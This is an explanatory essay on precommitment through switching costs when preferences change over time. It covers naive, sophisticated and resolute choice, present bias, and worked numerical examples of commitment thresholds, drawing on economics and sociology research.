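# Precommitment through switching costs when preferences change between decisions

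## Preferences that change between decisions, and three ways to choose

Precommitment means restricting or penalising one's own later choices in order to keep to today's plan. A saver who puts money into an account she cannot touch for five years is precommitting, and so is a smoker who promises a friend a large sum for every cigarette she smokes. Precommitment mostly makes sense for someone who expects to want something different later. The smoker's promise works through a switching cost, which is a loss she suffers only if she changes course. It can keep her from smoking because a cigarette has to be worth more to her than the loss.

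The modern theory of changing preferences starts with Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). Strotz considered a person who works out the best way to spread a fixed stock of consumption over the coming years and is free to reconsider the plan at any time. He concluded that the person generally won't follow the plan, even if everything he expected about his future desires and means comes true. In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond added the example of the "potential addict", whose tastes will change once he has tried the thing that tempts him. The philosopher Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), took up Strotz's contrast between people who overlook the conflict between their present plans and later preferences and people who plan around it. He defended a third way of choosing, which he called resolute.

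### Five minutes or thirty

*Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2021) describes someone who has been working all morning and, at 1pm, would like to spend five minutes on social media. She faces two possible decision points, moments at which she can continue what she is doing or change it. At 1pm she either logs on or keeps working. If she keeps working, the decision tree ends and she never goes online. If she logs on, she reaches a second decision point at 1:05, where she either logs off after her five minutes or stays for the full thirty.

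So the three possible outcomes are five minutes, thirty minutes, or never. The difficulty is that her ranking of them changes over time.

| Time | Her ranking if she logged on | Her ranking if she did not |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00pm | five, never, thirty | five, never, thirty |
| 1:05pm | thirty, five, never | five, never, thirty |
| 1:31pm | five, never, thirty | five, never, thirty |

The right-hand column never changes. Logging on causes the new ranking, so she could avoid it by not logging on. The new ranking is also short-lived. By 1:31 she is back at work and considers half an hour online the worst of the three.

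Writers usually call the person at 1pm the earlier self and the person at 1:05 the later self. Some mean this fairly literally (Strotz wrote that the individual over time is "an infinity of individuals"), but the labels are useful even if taken less literally. A self here is the agent at one decision point, with the preferences she has then.

At 1pm, her best plan is to log on and then log off after five minutes, but at 1:05 she would rather stay logged on. This is dynamic inconsistency, in which the later self prefers not to carry out the plan that was best by the earlier self's preferences. In her case, it is caused by a preference shift, a change in how she ranks the same outcomes.

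People also drop their plans for reasons other than a change in preferences. Suppose that at 1:05 she learns from a message that her two o'clock deadline has moved to Friday, and she stays online for half an hour. She is responding to new information, and would have planned the half hour at 1pm if she had known about the deadline then. A decent test in general is whether the earlier self would still object if she had the same news. Or suppose she misreads the clock and logs off at 1:30, thinking it is 1:05. This is a mistake, because she wanted to spend only five minutes online the whole time.

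A foreseen change in circumstances is easier to confuse with a preference shift. Pettigrew mentions a person who at twenty prefers a rollercoaster to a vintage steam train and at ninety prefers the train. On one reading, he has always wanted physical pleasure, and what gives it to him has changed with his body. If so, when planning his whole life at twenty, he would choose the train for age ninety, and at ninety he would be happy to ride it. His choices change with age, but they are not inconsistent.

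Preferences can also shift without a change of taste in the everyday sense. *Here, there and everywhere* (Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo, 2026) lists several other sources of such shifts that mathematicians now study, including risk aversion that depends on an investor's current wealth. Each time her wealth changes, the investor judges her remaining choices by a slightly different standard, and she may no longer want the plan she made under the old one.

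### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Naive choice means picking the plan that looks best now and wrongly assuming that one will follow it. At 1pm the naive chooser logs on, intending to log off at 1:05. At 1:05 staying looks best, so she stays. She ends up logged on for thirty minutes, the outcome she ranks last at 1pm and will rank last again at 1:31. She does what she most prefers at each decision point, which is why Pettigrew presents the case as a problem for the standard theory of rational choice. Strotz called such people "spendthrifts"; later writers call them naive or myopic.

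Hammond (2026) uses the *Odyssey* to revisit his potential addict in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*. Sailors on their way home can pass close to the Sirens' island and arrive early, or make a detour and arrive late. The naive sailors take the short route. When they hear the singing, they face a choice they had not expected, to sail on or to stay and die, and no sailor so far has had the willpower to sail on. They do as badly as the social-media user, but their error is slightly different. She knows that she will have a choice at 1:05 and is wrong about what she will do, whereas the sailors don't know the choice is coming. Hammond now reads the story mainly as one about discovering new possibilities, though he and others used to read it as one about changing tastes.

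Sophisticated choice means predicting what one's later selves will do and then choosing the best action given that prediction. The method is backward induction, which solves a sequence of decisions by working out the last one first:

1. At 1:05, if she has logged on, she will prefer thirty minutes to five. So she will stay.
2. Logging on at 1pm therefore leads to thirty minutes, whatever she intends when she does it.
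3. Not logging on leads to never.
4. At 1pm she prefers never to thirty minutes. So she does not log on.

Strotz called this consistent planning, which he described as rejecting any plan one will not follow through and looking for the best of those that remain. The idea extends to any number of decision points by treating the successive selves as players in a game. In *Who Are I*, a survey of the mathematics, He and Zhou (2021) call a strategy an equilibrium if the action it prescribes at every date and in every situation is the best one by that date's preferences, assuming all later selves also follow the strategy.

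Resolute choice means adopting the best plan and following it later, even against one's preferences at that time. The resolute chooser logs on at 1pm, planning to log off at 1:05. At 1:05 she would rather stay, and nothing prevents her from staying, but she logs off because that was the plan. She therefore gets the five minutes online that she planned. There is a long dispute over whether people can do this and whether it would be rational.

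The term "pre-committed" can be misleading here. Mathematicians often use it for an agent who computes the best plan at the start and carries it out regardless of what she would later prefer. In their models, she behaves exactly like the resolute chooser. But they typically assume that she can commit, without asking how, whereas the resolute chooser is interesting because she keeps to her plan with every other option still open.

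### What foresight leaves out of reach

The sophisticated chooser avoids the half hour, but she also misses the five minutes, which she wanted at 1pm and would have been glad of at 1:31. She gives them up only because she can't trust herself at 1:05. By predicting what her later self will do, she gets the middle outcome. To do better she needs to change what her later self will do, since predicting it more accurately won't help.

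A commitment device is supposed to fill this gap by restricting an agent's later options or making some of them more expensive or troublesome. Pettigrew gives the user an extra decision point, at 12:59, when she can install an app that will log her off after five minutes. If she installs it and then logs on, she gets five minutes online, minus any expense or bother from the app. She installs it if she prefers that outcome to never going online. This is still sophisticated choice, applied to a larger decision tree.

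She does not quite get her favourite outcome, because she has to pay for the app. Ulysses (Odysseus) is in the same position in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*. He would most like to hear the Sirens without being tied up and then sail home. The best he can do is listen while tied to the mast and reach Ithaca with some discomfort and loss of dignity, which he rightly prefers to staying on the island for good.

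The app and the ropes take an option away. Strotz saw that an agent could also leave the option open and contrive "a penalty for his future self" for choosing it. A switching cost can serve as that penalty.

### Present bias

The social-media user brings the shift on herself by logging on. In the kind of shift that economists have studied most, the passing of time is enough. Present bias means giving extra weight to what happens now over everything later. The standard model expresses it with a single number below 1, beta. A payoff counts in full if it arrives now, and the agent multiplies it by beta if it arrives at any later date, be it tomorrow or in ten years:

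$$U = u_0 + \beta\,(u_1 + u_2 + u_3 + \dots)$$

Here $u_0$ is the payoff now and $u_1$, $u_2$ and so on are the payoffs in later periods. (The full model also shrinks each payoff a little for every period of delay. Leaving this out keeps the arithmetic simple.)

Suppose an agent with a beta of 0.6 can have 10 units of satisfaction on day 10 or 15 units on day 11. On day 0 both rewards lie in the future, so she values them at 6 and 9 and plans to wait for the larger one. On day 10 the smaller reward is immediate and counts for its full 10, while the larger still counts for 9, so she takes the smaller one. She has learned nothing new, and the rewards have not changed. With these rewards, the reversal occurs for any beta below two thirds. At 0.7, the larger reward would be worth 10.5 to her on day 10, and she would wait.

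Impatience alone does not have this effect. Suppose a very impatient person multiplies a payoff by 0.6 for each day of delay. On day 10 she too values the smaller reward at 10 and the larger, later one at 9, so she takes the smaller. But she had planned to do so since day 0, because each extra day of waiting reduces a payoff's value by the same 40 per cent, which keeps her ranking of the two rewards constant.

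Strotz proved that, in his model, discounting at a constant rate like this is the only kind that never leads to a conflict. Let $\lambda(t)$ be the weight that the agent at date 0 gives to satisfaction at date $t$, and $u'(t)$ the extra satisfaction she would get from consuming slightly more at that date. Her best plan at date 0 makes $\lambda(t)\,u'(t)$ equal at all dates, because otherwise she could gain by moving a little consumption from one date to another. When she reconsiders at a later date $\tau$, every remaining date is closer by $\tau$, so the best plan now makes $\lambda(t-\tau)\,u'(t)$ equal at all remaining dates. The same plan can satisfy both conditions only if the ratio of $\lambda(t-\tau)$ to $\lambda(t)$ is the same for every $t$. This holds for every $\tau$ only if $\lambda(t)=k^t$ for some constant $k$. The beta weights don't have this form, because tomorrow counts beta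 times as much as today, while the day after tomorrow counts as much as tomorrow.

Preferences change between decisions when the weight a person gives an event depends on its *distance* from the present. Strotz's example is the pleasure of drinking champagne next 26 September. If he looks forward to it because that is his birthday, the weight he gives it stays the same as the day approaches. If the weight depends on how far off the day is, it will probably grow, and his plans will shift with it. He supposed that most people start life with a tendency to overvalue the near future and that parents and social pressure train them to act more consistently. He based this on familiar habits, such as resolving to start saving next month, and had no measurements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes a similar person, who always plans to save for her retirement but,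 whenever she has the chance, prefers one more small indulgence first.

With present bias, the sophisticated chooser sometimes does worse than the naive one. Suppose beta is one half, and a bottle of wine is worth 4 if the agent opens it this week, 6 next week and 10 the week after.

- The naive agent compares 4 now with half of 10, decides to wait for the third week, and puts the bottle away. Next week she compares 6 with 5 and opens it. She gets 6.
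- The sophisticated agent foresees that she will open it next week. So waiting is worth only half of 6 to her, which is 3, and she opens the bottle at once. She gets 4.

Judged from a week before the first of the three dates, the best plan was to wait for the 10, and the naive agent came closer to it because her false belief that she would hold out made her wait a week. He and Zhou report a general result from the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin that sophisticated agents tend to take immediate rewards too early. He and Zhou add that there may be no common standard for saying that one type of agent chooses better than another, since the selves disagree about what counts as better. Still, the example gives some reason to doubt that sophistication is a cure, because an agent who foresees her later weakness may simply give in sooner.

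### Shifts that pass and shifts that last

In the cases so far, the shift is temporary. The social-media user returns to her old ranking when she logs off. The would-be saver, as her case is usually described, regrets each indulgence soon afterwards, though her shift returns with the next chance to save. Most people sympathize with the earlier self in cases of temptation, probably because the shift passes and the self at 1:31 agrees with her.

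Other preference changes last. Pettigrew imagines a person deciding whether to adopt a child. He has a close group of friends and spends much of his free time helping to run an evening club for cognitively disabled adults, and he prefers this life to being a parent. He also knows that if he adopted, he would come to love the child and would prefer being a parent. His old preferences would not return some months later. Changed circumstances explain the rollercoaster and train cases, but it is hard to explain this one the same way because, as Pettigrew points out, it is unclear what single thing he would have wanted both before and after adopting.

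The adoption case also differs from temptation. He will be content whether he stays childless or adopts, so he will not later want to undo what he did. His problem is that he has no way to tell which of the two sets of preferences should guide the choice.

A lasting shift in preferences produces dynamic inconsistency only if the person faces another decision after it. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a person who values self-direction joins the police, knowing that recruits nearly always come to share their colleagues' more conformist values. To extend the example, suppose she plans to leave after two years. When the two years are up, she prefers to stay, and she always will. If she had set up a penalty for staying when she joined, it would now hold her to a plan that none of her later selves wants.

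## How a switching cost holds a later self to an earlier choice

A student decides on Monday how to spend Saturday. She can book a full day with a maths tutor (A) or a boat trip with friends (B). On Saturday morning she can still change her booking, at a cost, and by then her preferences will have shifted.

| | Value to her on Monday | Value to her on Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| A: a day with the tutor | 10 | 4 |
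| B: the boat trip | 6 | 9 |

On Monday she prefers A by 4, and on Saturday she prefers B by 5. The 5 is her switching gain, meaning what she would gain on Saturday by moving from A to B if the move were free. If it costs $c$, she gets $9-c$ by changing and 4 by staying. So she stays if and only if

$$4 \ge 9-c, \quad \text{which means} \quad c \ge 5.$$

Her commitment threshold, the smallest switching cost at which the later self stays with the earlier choice, is therefore 5. In general, the threshold equals the later self's value for the alternative minus her value for what she already has. It does not depend on how she valued the options on Monday, so even if she had valued the tutoring at 100 then, a switching cost of 4 would not keep her from switching.

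The two most important assumptions are that both selves measure the cost in the same units and that an indifferent agent stays with the earlier choice. The first means that a cost of 3 lowers the value of the day by 3 for both the Monday self and the Saturday self. The second is why a cost of exactly 5 is enough. The other assumptions are that the student can't avoid the cost, bears it when she switches, and gets nothing from a booking she gives up.

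The student and her numbers are made up, and her results are calculated here, but the rule comes from *Futile Attempts at Self-Control* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2009). The paper models a person who decides in advance how large a cost to put on consuming something harmful. The smallest cost that stops her equals what her later self would gain by consuming, under the same assumptions about units and indifference as here. The paper's example is a gambler who can have casinos near her home exclude her. The cost of gambling is then the trip to the nearest casino that will let her in. The gambler only sets the cost, whereas the student must also decide which booking to start with.

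*Commitment Contracts*, a review of the field by Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), illustrates the same condition with a runner, Rachel, who promises a friend $1000 if she walks during a ten-mile training run. Partway through, she wants to walk, but she will walk and pay only if walking is worth more than $1000 to her at that point. The review also includes arrangements that make a choice "perhaps infinitely expensive", so the ropes that tie Ulysses to the mast can be seen as a very large switching cost.

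### What the student gets at each cost

The next table shows how well the student does by her Monday values, since she would use those values to decide on Monday whether she wants the cost. The naive student expects to keep her booking, while the sophisticated one correctly predicts what she will do on Saturday.

| Cost of changing | Naive student | Sophisticated student |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | books A, changes to B, gets 6 | gets 6 with either booking |
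| 3 | books A, changes to B, gets 3 | books B, gets 6 |
| 4.9 | books A, changes to B, gets 1.1 | books B, gets 6 |
| 5 or more | books A, keeps it, gets 10 | books A, keeps it, gets 10 |

A cost that is too small leaves the naive student worse off than no cost at all, because she still ends up on the boat and has paid to get there. Her welfare falls steadily as the cost rises towards 5, then rises by almost 9 when it reaches 5. The jump is so large because the two selves disagree. At a cost of 5 she is indifferent on Saturday between staying and changing, so a tiny increase is enough to make her stay, but by Monday's values staying is much better. Heidhues and Kőszegi point out that such jumps are typical of models with inconsistent preferences. An agent whose preferences never change is also close to indifferent when she switches from one action to another, but she has no other self who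 disagrees, so her welfare barely changes.

If the switching cost is 5 or more, the student keeps the tutor and never incurs it, so she gets her full 10 whether the cost is 5 or 500. In Pettigrew's social-media example, by contrast, the user pays for the app even when everything goes to plan. Heidhues and Kőszegi allow for both kinds of cost. Their gambler incurs the travel cost only if she gambles, but getting onto the exclusion lists takes effort whether or not she gambles, and the effort grows with each casino she adds. If the sophisticated student had to pay to set up a switching cost of 5, she would accept any price below 4, the difference between the 10 she gets with it and the 6 she gets without it.

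An example in *Commitment*, an online textbook chapter by the economist Jason Collins, shows the two kinds of expense together. A shopper wants a jacket worth 45 to her, which she can afford in month three only if she saves in months one and two. Each month's money would give her 10 if she spent it at once. Her beta is one half, so she counts anything in a later month at half its value. In month one she would like to save, because half of 45 is 22.5 and spending as she goes is worth only 20. In month two, however, spending both months' money would give her 20, and half of month three's 10 brings the total to 25. That is more than 22.5, so she would spend. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this and never starts saving.

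Collins's solution is lay-by, in which she pays the shop a deposit and a small fee and the shop keeps the jacket for her. The fee reduces her satisfaction by 1, to 21.5, which is still better than 20. A switching cost could leave her slightly better off. Her gain from raiding the savings in month two is 2.5 (25 minus 22.5), so an immediate cost of 2.5 for raiding them would be enough to stop her. Since she would never incur that cost, she would have the full 22.5.

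### The first choice changes too

The sophisticated student never changes her booking on Saturday, whatever the switching cost. If the cost is below 5, she books the boat on Monday, and if it is 5 or more, she books the tutor and keeps the booking. The cost affects her only through what she books on Monday. Someone who only counted cancellations would see none at a cost of 3 or 5, and might conclude that the cost made no difference to her.

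In *Which Early Withdrawal Penalty Attracts the Most Deposits to a Commitment Savings Account?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2020) asked people to divide money between an ordinary account and one that restricted early withdrawals. They randomly assigned the restricted account a penalty of 10 per cent, a penalty of 20 per cent, or a complete ban. Neither people with stable preferences nor naive people see a reason to want a stiffer penalty. Yet higher penalties sometimes increased deposits into the restricted account and never reduced them. Beshears and colleagues took this as a sign that some participants were sophisticated and valued the penalty because it would stop them from withdrawing early. When the restricted account paid more interest, the size of the penalty affected deposits less, which suggests that other participants were naive or had no present bias.

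People can also fail to foresee the switching cost itself, which is a different mistake from naive choice. In three experiments on consumers' search and switching, Zauberman (2003) found that people preferred to keep their immediate costs low and did not anticipate how later switching costs would affect them. Suppose the student knows that she'll want the boat on Saturday but forgets that cancelling the tutor would cost her 6. She thinks she will end up on the boat whatever she books, so she books it now and gets 6. If she had booked the tutor, the cancellation cost would have kept her from switching, and she would have got 10.

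### Being nearly right about oneself

So far the size of the cost was a given. Often the person chooses it herself, and then a mistake about her later preferences leads to a mistake about the cost. Suppose that larger costs are slightly more expensive to set up, so that the student picks the smallest one she thinks will work. If she expects a switching gain of 3 on Saturday, she sets the cost at 3, books the tutor, changes to the boat and gets 3. If she expects a gain of 4.9, she gets 1.1. If she expects no gain at all, she sets no cost and gets 6. (These figures leave out the set-up expense, which makes the failed attempts a little worse still.)

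The more she knows about herself, the worse she does, until her belief is exactly right and her result jumps to 10. Heidhues and Kőszegi show that this holds generally in their model when the person is certain of a wrong belief. The worst beliefs are very close to the truth but give the truth itself zero probability. They conclude that teaching consumers about their taste for immediate gratification can leave them worse off. In their everyday example, someone buys a small bag of crisps for a football match to avoid overeating. At half time she drives to the supermarket for more, so she overeats and also misses the start of the second half.

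The result depends on the student being able to set the cost very precisely. If the tutor offers only two contracts, one with free cancellation and one with a cancellation fee of 6, a student who expects a gain of 3 will take the fee of 6, and it will hold her. A little doubt also helps. Suppose she assigns probability $q$ to the true gain of 5 and otherwise expects 3. With a cost of 3, she expects to get 10 if the gain is 3 and only 3 if it is 5, which averages $10-7q$. If a cost of 5 takes 1 more to set up, it is worth 9 to her, so she will choose it whenever $q$ is above one seventh. Heidhues and Kőszegi derive a similar cutoff for their own model. In practice, the danger is greatest for confident people, since anyone who allows for her worst Saturdays will probably leave some margin.

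There is field evidence that people set costs too low. For *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) worked with a bank in the Philippines that offered a new savings account to about half of 913 people, most of them on low incomes. Clients promised to make regular deposits and chose their own penalty for falling three instalments behind. The account was taken up by 27 per cent of those offered it, and 55 per cent of these clients defaulted and lost between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage. Four fifths of the clients had chosen the lowest penalty the bank allowed.

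The timing of the defaults suggests that the penalties were too low. Most clients either stopped right after the opening deposit or finished the whole plan, whereas random events such as illness or lost income should have produced more failures in between. People who appeared to be present-biased and aware of it also signed up less often, chose higher penalties when they did sign up, and defaulted less. This fits the theory well, though John could not observe how large a penalty each client would have needed, and measured awareness through survey questions about hypothetical restaurant vouchers. The average benefit of the account was large. By their target date, people who received the offer had saved 429 pesos (about $10) more with the bank than the comparison group, even after penalties. But the account seems to have helped a sizeable minority a lot while costing most clients a day's pay.

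John also considers a rule that sets a minimum penalty. If the student was about to choose a penalty of 3, a minimum of 4 would harm her, because she would still change to the boat and would end up with 2 instead of 3. A minimum of 5 would help her by keeping her from changing. A high minimum can also help by deterring a person who would otherwise have signed up for a penalty too weak to hold them to their choice.

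### A compromise makes smaller costs useful

The jump at 5 arises partly because the student has only two options. If we add a third, M, she can spend the morning with the tutor and the afternoon on the beach. M is worth 8 to her on Monday and 7 on Saturday, and any change of booking still costs $c$.

From M, her gain on Saturday from changing to the boat is 9 minus 7. So a cost of 2 keeps her in M, although it takes 5 to keep her in A. (From A she could also change to M, but for the same cost she prefers the boat.) Working backwards from Saturday gives the result of each booking by Monday's values:

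| Cost of changing | If she books A | If she books M | If she books B |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 2 | ends in B, $6-c$ | ends in B, $6-c$ | stays, 6 |
| from 2 up to 5 | ends in B, $6-c$ | stays, 8 | stays, 6 |
| 5 or more | stays, 10 | stays, 8 | stays, 6 |

The sophisticated student books the boat when the switching cost is below 2, the half day when it is at least 2 but below 5, and the full day when it is 5 or more. A cost of 3, which didn't help her before, now raises her result from 6 to 8. The naive student gains nothing from M, because she still books the full day, which looks best on Monday. At a cost of 3, she still ends up with 3.

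With more options in between, the jump disappears for the sophisticated student. Suppose she can book the tutor for any fraction $x$ of the day, and that she values the booking at $6+4x$ on Monday and $9-5x$ on Saturday. (A half day is then worth 6.5 on Saturday, slightly less than M.) On Saturday she would gain $5x$ by dropping the tutoring, so a switching cost of $c$ can hold her to a fraction of at most $c/5$. A cost of 3 holds her to three fifths of a day, worth 8.4 on Monday, and each extra unit of cost, up to a total of 5, raises the Monday value by 0.8. Heidhues and Kőszegi likewise note that when people can choose how much to consume, a punishment below the best level can still greatly reduce the problem.

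Compromises also affect how large a switching cost she should set up if setting it up is expensive. With M available, a switching cost of 2 gets her 8 and a switching cost of 5 gets her 10. If the larger one is more expensive to set up by more than 2, she does better with the smaller one and half a day of maths.

### A charge that arrives later

The penalty for breaking a commitment often comes later. Suppose the tutor bills the student at the end of the month for a late cancellation. If the student has a beta of 0.5, she counts the bill at half its size when she decides on Saturday, but she counts the switching gain of 5 in full because she enjoys the boat trip that day. The bill therefore deters her only if it is at least 10.

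Collins works through a similar case using stickK, a website where people stake money that they lose if they miss their own goals. A smoker with a beta of one half can get 5 from smoking now or 8 from better health later, which counts as 4 when she decides. She stakes 5, payable later, which counts as 2.5. Smoking is then worth 5 minus 2.5 to her, which is less than 4, so she abstains. A stake of 2 would have been enough, because the switching gain is only 1 and a later loss counts as half.

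Getting the size of a switching cost wrong can also do more harm when the cost is delayed. On Monday both Saturday and the end of the month are in the future, so beta reduces both equally, and the student compares the full bill with the 6 she gets from the boat trip. If the bill is 9, it feels like 4.5 on Saturday, so she cancels, and by Monday's values she ends up with 6 minus 9, or −3. An immediate cost would have left her with slightly more than 1 at worst, because any cost high enough to leave her with less would have stopped her from cancelling.

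The timing can also be reversed, so that the effort of changing comes immediately and the gain comes later. Beta then shrinks the gain. She values a gain of 5 at only 2.5, so an immediate switching cost of 2.5 is enough to keep her where she is.

### When she cannot be sure how far her preferences will shift

Suppose the weather on Saturday affects how much she wants to go on the boat trip. The trip will be worth either 7 or 11 to her that day, with equal probability, so her switching gain from A will be either 3 or 7. By her Monday values, the trip is worth 6 in either case.

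- A cost of 3 keeps her with the tutor half the time. If she books the tutor she gets 10 or 3, which averages 6.5.
- At a cost of 5 she also stays half the time, but pays more when she leaves. She gets 10 or 1, an average of 5.5.
- At a cost of 7 she always stays and gets 10.

Booking the boat gives the sophisticated student 6 for certain, so she books the tutor when the switching cost is 3 or 7 and the boat when it is 5. Raising the cost from 3 to 5 is a waste because a cost of 5 never keeps her with the tutor when a cost of 3 would have failed to. When the cost is 5, booking the tutor is worth it only if the probability that she will keep that booking is above five ninths.

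Even a careful planner sometimes pays the switching cost when she is uncertain about the future. Heidhues and Kőszegi find that a person whose beliefs about herself fall in a narrow range sets a cost high enough for the worst case in that range. If her beliefs are widely spread, she may set a lower cost and accept that she will sometimes give in and pay it. In John's model, a saver is uncertain about her income. She picks a penalty large enough to make her save, but in some periods she loses her income, can't save and owes the penalty anyway. She weighs the expected penalty against the expected benefit of the plan, and may reasonably refuse to commit if she would need a very large penalty.

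Strotz thought that uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities was the main reason people do not commit themselves more often, since they are also willing to pay to keep their options open. Laibson (2015) reached a compatible conclusion from a formal model, in which even present-biased agents who correctly predict their own behavior choose commitment only in special cases.

### What the cost means to the later self

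The assumption that both selves measure the cost in the same units often fails when the cost is money. Suppose that on Monday the student counts $10 as one unit of satisfaction, so a $50 fee is a cost of 5 units. By Saturday, with her friends waiting at the harbour, she cares about money half as much. The fee now feels like 2.5 units, and she cancels. To stop her, the fee would have had to be $100, which she would count as 10 units on Monday. If instead she were short of cash on Saturday and cared about money twice as much as on Monday, $25 would be enough.

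Delaying a charge has the same effect as making the later self care less about money. If the later self gives a charge a fraction $r$ of the weight the earlier self gives it, the threshold in the earlier self's units is $5/r$. With a beta of 0.5 and a bill that arrives later, $r$ is 0.5 and the threshold is 10.

The $100 threshold is the most she would pay on Saturday to be on the boat, and one could find it out that day by asking her. This doesn't require comparing one self's satisfaction with the other's, which Strotz considered as difficult as comparing the satisfaction of two people. That comparison is needed only to judge whether the 4 she gains from the commitment by Monday's values outweighs the 5 she loses by Saturday's.

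The later self may also suffer from temptation even when she resists it. Bryan and colleagues give the example of a diner who orders fish but would have been happier if steak had not been on the menu. In the usual model of present bias, the steak does her no harm unless she orders it. In a model by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, resisting it is itself unpleasant. Heidhues and Kőszegi add a penalty $k$ to a version of this model. A person who abstains gets 1 minus the discomfort of temptation, and one who consumes the product gets $-k$. The discomfort is $\alpha(1-k)$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the temptation, so the penalty makes the product less tempting.

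Suppose the strength is 1.5 and setting up the penalty involves no expense. With no penalty, she consumes and gets 0. A penalty of 0.2 is just enough to make her abstain, but the struggle leaves her at −0.2, which is worse than giving in with no penalty. With a penalty of 0.5, she abstains and gets 0.25. A penalty above the minimum therefore helps a person like this, even though she abstains either way. This gives her a reason to leave a margin, and being slightly wrong about herself is no longer the worst position to be in.

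In all these calculations, the later self weighs the cost against the gain. Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, doubts that present-biased people decide this way. He argues that the evidence fits better with two systems, one fast and automatic and the other slow and deliberate, than with a series of selves who all calculate. If he is right, a cost larger than the gain from switching may not be enough to prevent the switch. A student who sets off for the harbour before remembering the cancellation fee has not compared 9 minus 5 with 4. The fee might have stopped her only if something had reminded her of it in time.

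## What counts as a switching cost, who enforces it and how it can be escaped

An agent incurs a switching cost for changing her choice, whatever she changes to and however good or bad her first choice was. A cancellation fee is a switching cost, but a locked account and a gym membership paid in advance are not, though they may also look like ways of sticking to a plan.

To see how much this matters, take a saver with a beta of one half. In January she starts putting money into a fund towards the deposit on a flat. The deposit will be worth 8 to her when she has it, so in June, when she could still take the money out, she counts it as 4. One of three things then comes up:

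- Friends invite her on a holiday worth 7, leaving at once. In June she would rather go. In January, when everything was still in the future, she ranked the holiday below the deposit.
- Her roof leaks, and repairing it immediately is worth 14. She would have wanted that in January too.
- She finds out that her fund charges high fees. Moving the money to a cheaper fund would get her a deposit worth 12, which she counts in June as 6. Again, both selves are in favour.

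Only the holiday involves a preference shift, so an ideal device would stop her from going and leave her free to do the other two. The table shows what she does in June under seven arrangements.

| Arrangement | Friends invite her | The roof leaks | She finds a cheaper fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | goes | repairs it | moves the money |
| Switching cost of 5 | stays in the fund | repairs it and pays 5 | stays in the bad fund |
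| Account locked until December | stays in the fund | can't repair it | stays in the bad fund |
| Fine of 5 for going on holiday | stays in the fund | repairs it | moves the money |
| Bonus of 5 for leaving the money alone | stays in the fund | repairs it and loses the bonus | stays in the bad fund |
| A month's notice for withdrawals | stays in the fund | repairs it a month late | moves the money a month late |
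| Joining fee of 5, already paid | goes | repairs it | moves the money |

The switching cost stops the holiday, because she would get 7 minus 5 by going and 4 by staying. This lets her repair the roof, but it also keeps her in the bad fund, where neither self wants her to be. Her commitment threshold is 3 for the holiday and only 2 for the cheaper fund, so any switching cost that stops the holiday also stops the move to the cheaper fund. The threshold for the fund is lower because its benefit comes later and beta halves it, while the holiday counts in full.

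With the locked account she needn't guess in January how tempted she will be, but the roof goes on leaking until December.

The fine does best in the table, but she could only have set it up if she knew in January that holidays would be the problem. If her friends had offered to sell her a motorbike instead, the fine would have made no difference.

Rachel's promise to pay $1000 if she walked during her training run was also a fine on one named option. A fine on one of two options is the same as a switching cost once the agent has chosen the other, but not before. Suppose the student who must choose between a tutor and a boat trip faces a fine of 3 for going on the boat, and can change her booking freely. On Saturday she will go on the boat whatever she booked, and by her Monday values she ends up with 3. With a switching cost of 3 instead, she could book the boat on Monday and get the full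 6. So a fine too small to stop the agent hurts her even if she is sophisticated, whereas she could have avoided a small switching cost by choosing differently at the start.

In June, the bonus has the same effect as the switching cost, since the saver loses 5 by leaving in either case. (A bonus paid in December would have to be twice as large, like the tutor's delayed bill.) But somebody has to pay the bonus when everything goes to plan, and it makes the fund more attractive in January. She might pick the bad fund because of its bonus. An outsider also can't easily tell whether a person who accepts such an offer wants to bind herself or just wants the money. Bryan and colleagues don't count a contract as a commitment device if it compensates the customer in advance for being locked in. They argue that one generally has to know a person's motive as well as the contract's terms. A loan, for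 example, commits the borrower to regular payments, but most borrowers presumably want the cash.

The notice period costs her nothing and works by making her decide about July in June, while both the holiday and the deposit are still in the future. Beta halves both, so the holiday counts as 3.5 and the deposit as 4, and she doesn't give notice. She does give notice for the roof and the cheaper fund, because they still look better than staying. A notice period only works against preference changes that come from immediacy. It wouldn't stop the police recruit who came to prefer her new career for good, since she would have no trouble waiting a month.

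The joining fee is a sunk cost. She has lost it whatever she does next, so it doesn't affect her choice, and she goes on holiday. If the bank had instead taken a deposit of 5 and returned it only to people who stayed, she would have faced a switching cost.

### Side bets

Many switching costs arise without anyone planning them. In *Notes on the Concept of Commitment* (1960), the sociologist Howard Becker wrote that a person makes a "side bet" when she ties some other interest of hers to carrying on with what she is doing. An employee who would lose her pension by leaving has staked it on staying, even if she never thought of it as a stake. Becker held that people often make side bets just by taking part in social organisations, and that understanding a commitment requires knowing what people in that setting value.

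A side bet can also be deliberate. Thomas Schelling, in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), considers a buyer who would pay up to 20 but announces that he won't go above 16. The seller knows he would pay 20, so the announcement alone may not convince her. But if the buyer has bet a third party 5 that he won't go above 16, any higher price costs him more than 21 in total, and he will walk away. Becker used this example to explain what a side bet is.

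The buyer's bet is meant to influence the seller, whereas the saver is trying to control herself. According to Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, Schelling moved from the first kind of problem to the second in the mid-1970s, when he applied tactics from international conflict to people struggling for self-control. In a companion history, *Behavioral Consistency in Economics and Sociology*, Fontaine contrasts economists, who insist that commitment results from a decision to bind oneself, with sociologists, who see it more as the result of social forces acting on people's decisions. The difference matters in practice because someone who sets up a switching cost can try to match it to the temptation she expects, but nobody chose the size of a pension with the employee's future temptations in mind. The pension may be far too large for that purpose, and it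 holds her in a bad career as firmly as in a good one.

Drummond and Chell (2001), in *Life's chances and choices*, looked for this kind of entrapment in the careers of two solicitors, one successful and one not. They found some support for Becker, but also that rationalising events afterwards did much to make people persist. This led Drummond and Chell to wonder whether people become trapped or largely imprison themselves.

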